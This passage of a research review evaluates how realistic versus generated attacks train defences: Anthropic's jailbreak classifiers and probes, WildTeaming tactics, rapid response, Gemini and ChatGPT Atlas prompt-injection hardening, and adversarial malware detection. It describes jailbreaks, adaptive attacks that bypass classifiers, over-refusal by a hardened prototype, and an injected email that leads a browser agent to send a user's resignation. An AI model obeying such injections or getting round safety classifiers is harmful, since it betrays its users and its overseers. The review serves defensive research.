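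There is less evidence about the attacks. In an experiment with a quarter of the usual training data, classifiers generally became more robust as Anthropic altered the texts in more ways, which suggests that variety helps even without more data. Anthropic improved the prototype with attacks from automated red-teaming, but left them out of the second system because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to forbidden subjects. It gives no figures for either decision.

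In preliminary experiments, Anthropic also fine-tuned the chatbot on successful attacks. The training did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code, which is one reason Anthropic turned to separate classifiers. None of its tests compares generated attacks with the same number of attacks from real users or paid red-teamers.

### A classifier that reads both sides of a conversation

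Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), begins with weaknesses that further testing had found in the earlier design. Some attacks looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the prompt or only the answer. These attacks often made the chatbot less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the gap between the two suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce capability less.

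The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when Anthropic gave it the whole conversation. The improvement therefore came from giving the detector more of the conversation, not from adding new attacks to its training data. Liu and colleagues made a similar argument about PDF malware.

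An exchange classifier takes more computation, so Anthropic also tried a two-stage system in which a smaller classifier passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple linear formula applied to activations that the chatbot computes anyway. The table compares the four systems. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that gets the chatbot to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

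| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

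The first row covers classifiers of the old design that Anthropic set to refuse only a tiny share of traffic. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against them, which took an average of 27 hours each by the red-teamers' own estimates. The earlier prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The two tests used different models and questions, but the prototype's high refusal rate probably explains a good part of its success.

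Most of the fall in refusals came before the change of design. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in its 2025 paper, but Anthropic's later version of the old design, shown in the first row, refused only 0.073%. This earlier fall may partly reflect different policies and traffic.

The savings in computation are large and easy to verify, but the differences in robustness depend on very few events. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. By the Poisson formula for rare events, the chance of finding one or none would still have been

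$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 12\%.$$

This calculation treats queries as independent, but they aren't, because one person may use thousands of them on a single idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half the questions and the guarded model between tests.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. They hadn't found one for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that earlier system with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss attacks that better-equipped attackers would find.

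### Training the probe

The probe uses generated conversations too, and its training has to deal with labels that cover a whole conversation. A harmful answer often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening correctly. Anthropic therefore weights the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is set to 1. If the score is −4 in the opening and 2 in the harmful part, each token in the harmful part counts about 400 times as much. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on false alarms.

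On about 7,000 conversations from human red-teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of the attacks, close to the result for the larger classifier. Anthropic used only conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Vidgen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their annotators. The probe's result is evidence that training largely on generated text can protect against attacks that people write. It doesn't show how well the probe handles attackers who adapt to it, because the red-teamers had aimed these attacks at other systems.

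Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe tends to make different mistakes. Training the probe on more than a quarter of the available conversations did not improve results further.

### Tactics from real conversations

Anthropic took its jailbreak styles from published research and its own testing. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, instead drew them from the chat logs of ordinary users, who had not been asked to attack the models. The researchers started with about 17,000 harmful prompts from two public collections of conversations. They identified 35 tactics by reading some 200 of the prompts, then had GPT-4 search the rest for these tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 examples, which the researchers grouped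 into 5,688 distinct tactics.

Prompts from the jailbreak generator PAIR contained only 162 distinct tactics, but the researchers analysed about 40 times as many user prompts as PAIR prompts, so the totals are hard to compare. The average number of tactics per prompt, which is a fairer comparison, was 6.26 for real users, 4.64 for PAIR and 1.77 for HH-RLHF, an older public dataset for safety training.

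To make training data, language models rewrote harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The tactics are real, but no real attacker wrote the finished prompts. The models rewrote harmless requests in the same way, producing prompts that look like jailbreaks but contain only harmless requests. With plain harmful and harmless requests added, the dataset contains 262,000 prompts and responses.

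The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on general instructions and different parts of the dataset. In the table, the first three results columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of harmless look-alikes that the model refused.

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak templates written by people | Generated jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
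|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| older public datasets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| all four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| jailbreaks and look-alikes | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

The results on generated jailbreaks overstate how well the training works, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. Human-written templates are a better test, and training on the full dataset cut their success rate from 66% to 14%.

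The harmless look-alikes mattered for robustness as well as over-refusal. Without any harmless examples in training, the model refused more than half of the look-alikes, and templates written by people succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% otherwise. A likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything in the generator's style, which doesn't help against a template in another style. If harmless prompts share the style, the model has to rely on the request itself. Masrour and colleagues ran human texts through humanizers for much the same reason. The versions with fewer kinds of data apparently also had less data overall, so some of the difference may come from quantity.

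Training only on jailbreaks did not protect against 32.1% of plain harmful requests, so developers who train on elaborate attacks can't assume they have covered simple ones.

The older public datasets are a poor baseline for judging the new one. They included jailbreak templates of the kind tested, but training on them protected the model less well against those templates than training on the new dataset did. The researchers suspect that the responses in the older data are the cause, because many are better than an alternative response but are not good refusals. The researchers didn't train a model on tactics invented by a language model, so the study doesn't show that collecting tactics from real users is worth the effort.

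### Multiplying one observed attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through and tests how quickly a developer can block others of the same kind. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six kinds. A language model summarised the strategy in each example and made 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless user prompts.

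Averaged over three chat models, this reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants the classifier had not seen. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier refused as many prompts as before, a control that many of the studies discussed here lack. But the harmless training prompts came from WildChat, which was also used to measure refusals, so real users might have met more false alarms than the test found.

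Search patterns written by a language model to catch the attacks also worked well after one example, but they did much worse on the variants, as one would expect from a defence that relies on specific wording.

Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. The fine-tuned classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks when they repeated the observed attacks, and about 1.3% when they added generated ones instead. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that the variety of generated attacks helps, beyond the quantity of data. However, the study compared generated attacks with copies, not with 1,000 different attacks by real people, which might have worked better still. The researchers also produced the "observed" attacks with published attack software rather than collecting them from real users.

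The researchers fixed the variants in advance as modest changes to known strategies, and no attacker tried to evade the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might find ways to exploit it. Rapid response also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack, so it is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to misuse in which a single answer could do serious harm.

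### Prompt injection and the right response to it

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf. A model asked to summarise an inbox might then forward private messages to a stranger. The attack works because current models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from material they should only read.

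Google DeepMind described its defences in May 2025. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built automated attackers that keep running against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. A real attacker usually knows neither the victim's exact request nor the private information. The automated attackers therefore look for one text $a$ that works across $N$ invented situations:

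$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A\big(M(u_i,d_i,a)\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's request, $d_i$ is the private information and $M$ is the model's response. $A$ is 1 if the response would send the information to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The researchers test the resulting text on situations that the attacker did not use in the search. The text is a realistic attack because anyone could put it in an email and the test checks that it works.

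After attacking Gemini 2.0 in this way, Shi and colleagues used what they learned to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples, then tested the new model with attacks adapted to it. They conclude that this training made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They add that the training is clearly not enough on its own, since nobody can list every possible attack, and that a system needs further protection around the model.

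The claim about other abilities contrasts with the over-refusal in many hardened chat models. The difference may come partly from what the training teaches. A model that resists a jailbreak has to refuse the user, but one that resists a prompt injection should ignore the hidden text and finish the user's task, so refusing everything would count as a failure. A false positive here would be ignoring instructions that the user wanted followed, such as the steps in a shared document, and a test of general abilities could easily miss that.

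Two of their other findings affect how to interpret tests of such training. Many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Models that follow instructions better are also sometimes easier to attack, so a weak model can look secure because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. The tests covered the model without the additional safeguards around Google's products.

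### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a similar loop for an agent that clicks and types in a user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of the reasoning and actions the draft would produce in the browser agent. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

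OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It has already released one such version to all users of the browser. This method resembles AutoRobust, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues published success rates for their antivirus model. OpenAI says the training improves robustness, but its post gives no success rates for attacks or ordinary tasks.

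The attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. This makes attacks easier to find without making them less realistic. Realism depends more on the simulator, because if the simulated agent behaves differently from the real one, some of the training attacks may exploit weaknesses that exist only in the simulation. In the post's demonstration, a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation instead of drafting an out-of-office reply, but one example can't establish how often attacks carry over to the real agent.

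OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but it hopes to find new attacks before outsiders do. As evidence that it can, it says its internal attacker discovered strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor outside reports. It would be more useful to a developer to know whether outsiders keep reporting attacks that the internal attacker never found, because training on that attacker's output leaves those attacks uncovered, however many new strategies it discovers.

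## How to test whether realism made the difference

Most comparisons of realistic and synthetic training change more than realism. Researchers may also test the detectors on the realistic attack, or that attack may change inputs much more than the synthetic one does. Either difference makes realistic training look better than it is. Other differences can make it look worse, such as starting the realistic attack from far fewer files, as Tong and colleagues did with PDFs, or preparing its examples in advance while generating new synthetic ones during training.

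### Familiar attacks

In the Windows experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, AIMED was both the training attack and the test attack. Training on AIMED beat PGD training by 18 points, but that lead may owe as much to the detector having already trained on the test attack as to the attack's realism.

An experiment on images suggests how much a detector's familiarity with an attack can matter. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors to recognise images altered to mislead a classifier. After training on images altered with the PGD attack, all the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on new PGD images. The researchers then ran two adaptive attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. On CIFAR-10 photos, the average AUC fell to 0.13 and 0.12, which means the detectors usually gave altered images lower suspicion scores than untouched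 ones.

Lapid and colleagues then continued the training with one of the adaptive attacks. With the detectors set to flag 5% of untouched images, that attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 1%. The success rate of the other adaptive attack, which they used only for testing, fell from 85% to 2%. But the second attack is very similar to the first, with the same two goals and the same kind of noise.

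All these attacks added noise of up to 16 per pixel, so realism cannot explain the improvement. The improvement came from aiming the training attack at the detector, and perhaps partly from 20 extra passes of training. If the adaptive attack had also been realistic, the researchers would have seen a similar improvement and could easily have attributed it to realism.

Using examples from an attacker the model has already trained against makes a test easier still. In each round of AutoRobust, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on altered reports it had not seen, produced by the agent it had just trained against. This accuracy stayed near 100% throughout the 15 rounds, while the attack success rate fell only gradually. The researchers call the accuracy figure unrepresentative, so they used a new agent for their final test. A team that relied on the old agent's examples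 could have declared the model robust after one round.

Marchiori and colleagues generated all their optimised attacks against models without adversarial training, so their results are little evidence of how an adversarially trained model would fare against an attacker who can optimise attacks against it directly.

### Stronger attacks and more realistic ones

AIMED probably moved malware much further than PGD did, so its advantage might come from larger changes rather than realism. PGD may have made smaller changes because it stopped early. In the botnet experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues made PGD stop as soon as it fooled the model. If they kept this setting for malware, PGD would have stopped just after the substitute neural network's prediction changed. That would explain why raising PGD's size limit did not move the examples any further, and the random forest may have learned very little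 from them.

The comparison would be fairer if PGD continued until it had moved each file as far as AIMED did. But distance is an imperfect measure of strength, because an attack can greatly change features that the detector ignores. It would be better to match the attacks by how much they lower the score of the detector being trained. Researchers should also report how often each training attack fools that detector.

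### Equal numbers and equal computing time

Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each attack the same number of examples at first, then tried more synthetic ones. AIMED takes 45.3 seconds per example, so its 1,500 examples took

$$1{,}500\times45.3 = 67{,}950\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 19 hours. PGD takes 0.002 seconds per example and could have made about 34 million in that time. The study tried at most 6,000, which take 12 seconds. It therefore tested whether more PGD examples helped, but not whether PGD could match AIMED with the same computing time.

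Training on 34 million examples would make little sense, however. That is about 5,500 versions of every malicious training file, and at 24,222 features each, the examples would fill more than 3 terabytes. A developer with 19 hours would do better to attack the forest itself with a slower method that needs no gradient, and to repeat the attack after each round of retraining.

The same objection does not apply to MoEvA2, the evolutionary search on features. Its 6,000 examples took 36 seconds each, or 60 hours in total. That is more than three times as long as AIMED's examples took, and MoEvA2 still didn't help.

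The text experiment also gave the two kinds of training nearly equal computing time, apparently by accident. Four rounds of TextFooler training take about 2.8 seconds per text. The longest run with character edits had 20 rounds, and if the first again used ordinary texts, the other 19 took about 2.85 seconds per text. Character edits still protected the models less, so more computing time would probably not have closed the gap.

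These figures exclude the time spent training the models and the human work of designing the attacks. For example, AIMED needs a sandbox, and someone has to write MoEvA2's rules. A fair comparison would report results both for equal numbers of examples and for equal total computing time, since a developer may be short of either.

### Gains too small to measure

PGD training raised the forest's robust accuracy from 76.25% to 76.83%. The original forest's figure rests on 1,069 malicious files. If $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of files, the 95% margin of error is about

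$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7625\times0.2375}{1{,}069}}\approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. PGD's gain of 0.58 points is therefore indistinguishable from no gain, while AIMED's gain of 18.99 points is far too large to be chance. The margin for a difference between two such accuracies is wider, about 3.6 points, but the conclusion is the same.

This calculation treats the files as independent samples. But malware files from one family often share code, so an attack that works on one may work on the others, and the true margin may be wider. The margin also leaves out the randomness in training a forest and running an evolutionary attack. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary.

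On the other hand, the detectors faced largely the same files, so a file-by-file comparison could be more precise. PGD's gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it came from six files going from missed to caught and none going the other way, but not if seven improved and one got worse. Dyrmishi and colleagues report only the totals, not the results for each file.

They also tested each detector only on malware that it caught before the attack, which can raise a detector's score even if it stops no more attacks. Suppose the original forest catches 1,069 files before the attack and still catches 815 of them afterward, for a robust accuracy of 76.2%. If a retrained forest misses 50 of the other 254 files even before the attack but otherwise performs identically, its robust accuracy is 815 out of 1,019, or 80%, although it stops no additional attacks. Testing every detector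 on the same malicious files, including those it misses without an attack, avoids this problem.

### Tests that fail to find the weaknesses

Early work on image classifiers showed how badly a weak attack can mislead researchers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they could withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the model's gradient useless for an attack, for example by first processing the image randomly, but left the model's weaknesses in place. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

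Against noise of up to 8 per pixel, four of the seven defences classified between 0% and 9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, which does not rely on obfuscated gradients, classified 47% correctly. This is one reason adversarial training became the standard defence.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons. These include an attacker with full access doing worse than one without, random guessing finding evasions that the gradient attack misses, and larger changes not raising the success rate. The last sign appeared in AutoRobust, whose agents did slightly worse against an undefended model after the limit on their changes doubled.

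Attacks on the hardened image detectors that Lapid and colleagues trained made little progress after the first few steps, which the researchers interpret as resilience. But attacks would also stall if training had only made the gradient less useful. Testing the detectors with attacks that don't use gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

Athalye and colleagues expect an attack with no size limit to succeed every time, because unlimited noise can turn any image into any other. This check needs adjusting for realistic malware attacks. Malware has to keep working no matter how much its author adds, and a detector that relies on conserved features may withstand unlimited additions. Researchers should therefore run the check by changing the features directly, without requiring a working program. If the attack still fails on some files, it probably needs improving.

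By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all thirteen published defences they chose. They reduced the accuracy of each one to substantially below what had been claimed, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. One common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed.

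Tramèr and colleagues found that several of the defences were less robust than adversarial training alone when their developers combined them with it. They attribute this to training attacks that did not reliably find the model's weaknesses. If synthetic training does badly in a comparison, the cause may likewise be a poor attack that could be replaced with a better synthetic one.

Tramèr et al. (2020) also argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since then, so the claim may now be too strong, but it still applies to tests that use a fixed list of changes, like AutoRobust's.

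In 2025, Shi and colleagues found the same problem in language models' defences against prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published the same year, reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The choice of test attacks can matter as much as their quality. Marchiori and colleagues used seven optimised attacks. DeepFool and Square together accounted for 47% of the cases in which adversarial training backfired against these attacks, while FGSM and PGD, the attacks that developers most often train on, accounted for 15%. Testing with only FGSM and PGD would have missed most of the failures.

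### An experiment that separates realism from strength

A decisive experiment would use the same starting malware detector and the same method of choosing changes under two rules. One rule requires the altered program to still work, which the researchers check in a sandbox, while the other allows any change. Both versions of the method attack the current detector throughout training, so neither has an advantage in adapting to it.

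The researchers would run each version at three strengths, defined by how far it lowers the detector's score, and so produce six hardened detectors. Two more would serve as controls, one with the same amount of extra training on ordinary files and one trained on random changes that keep programs working. If $R$ is a detector's robust accuracy against realistic attacks, the effect of realism at strength $s$ is

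$$\Delta(s)=R(\text{working},s)-R(\text{broken},s).$$

Suppose a detector trained on weak attacks scores 60% when the attack files work and 58% when they are broken, while one trained on strong attacks scores 85% and 83%. Realism then adds 2 points and strength adds 25. Researchers who compared only weak, broken files with strong, working ones would find a difference of 27 points and might attribute all of it to realism.

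The researchers would do all this twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal computing time. They would then test every detector against every attack used in training and against attacks that no detector had trained on. The attacks held out of training should include whole families, such as every attack that adds content to a file. Holding out one synonym attack while training on another, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, shows only whether protection extends to a similar attack.

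Every hardened detector would face newly trained attackers that get the same number of attempts. At least one person should also design an attack for each detector after reading how the researchers trained it, spending equal time on each. Otherwise, a detector might look more robust only because the attack was poorly suited to it.

Before any of these tests, the researchers would reset each detector's threshold so that all the detectors flag the same share of harmless files. Those files should not come from the training data, and some should be newer than that data, because a detector that has learned to flag anything unfamiliar may look acceptable on older files.

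The number of test files depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two detectors, each needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

files, again assuming independent samples. With accuracy near 76%, a difference of 3 points takes about 3,200 files per detector, or 40 hours of AIMED attacks. Confirming a gain as small as PGD's 0.58 points would take about 84,000 files and 44 days per detector, which is hardly worthwhile for so little protection.

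The table shows how far some studies meet these conditions. "Crossed" means the researchers tested each hardened model with the attacks used to train the others.

| Study | Strength varied separately | Equal computing time | Crossed | Different family held out | New attacks on hardened model | Same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
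| Dyrmishi and colleagues | no | roughly, for text | no | no | yes | no |
| Lucas and colleagues | partly | no | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Lapid and colleagues | no | no | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Marchiori and colleagues | no | no | mostly | yes | no | no |

The designs of the last two studies show that some of the conditions are practical, although neither study set out to compare realistic with synthetic training. Marchiori and colleagues tested ten training strategies against thirteen attacks, and attacked examples made up 20% of the data in each of the nine adversarial strategies.

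Lucas and colleagues came closest to the full experiment when they compared training on broken files (Greedy) with training on working ones (Kreuk). The two detectors differed by 6 points against IPR, an attack neither had trained on, but with 100 test files the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points. The result is compatible with no benefit from realism or with a substantial one. About 670 files would have given an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.
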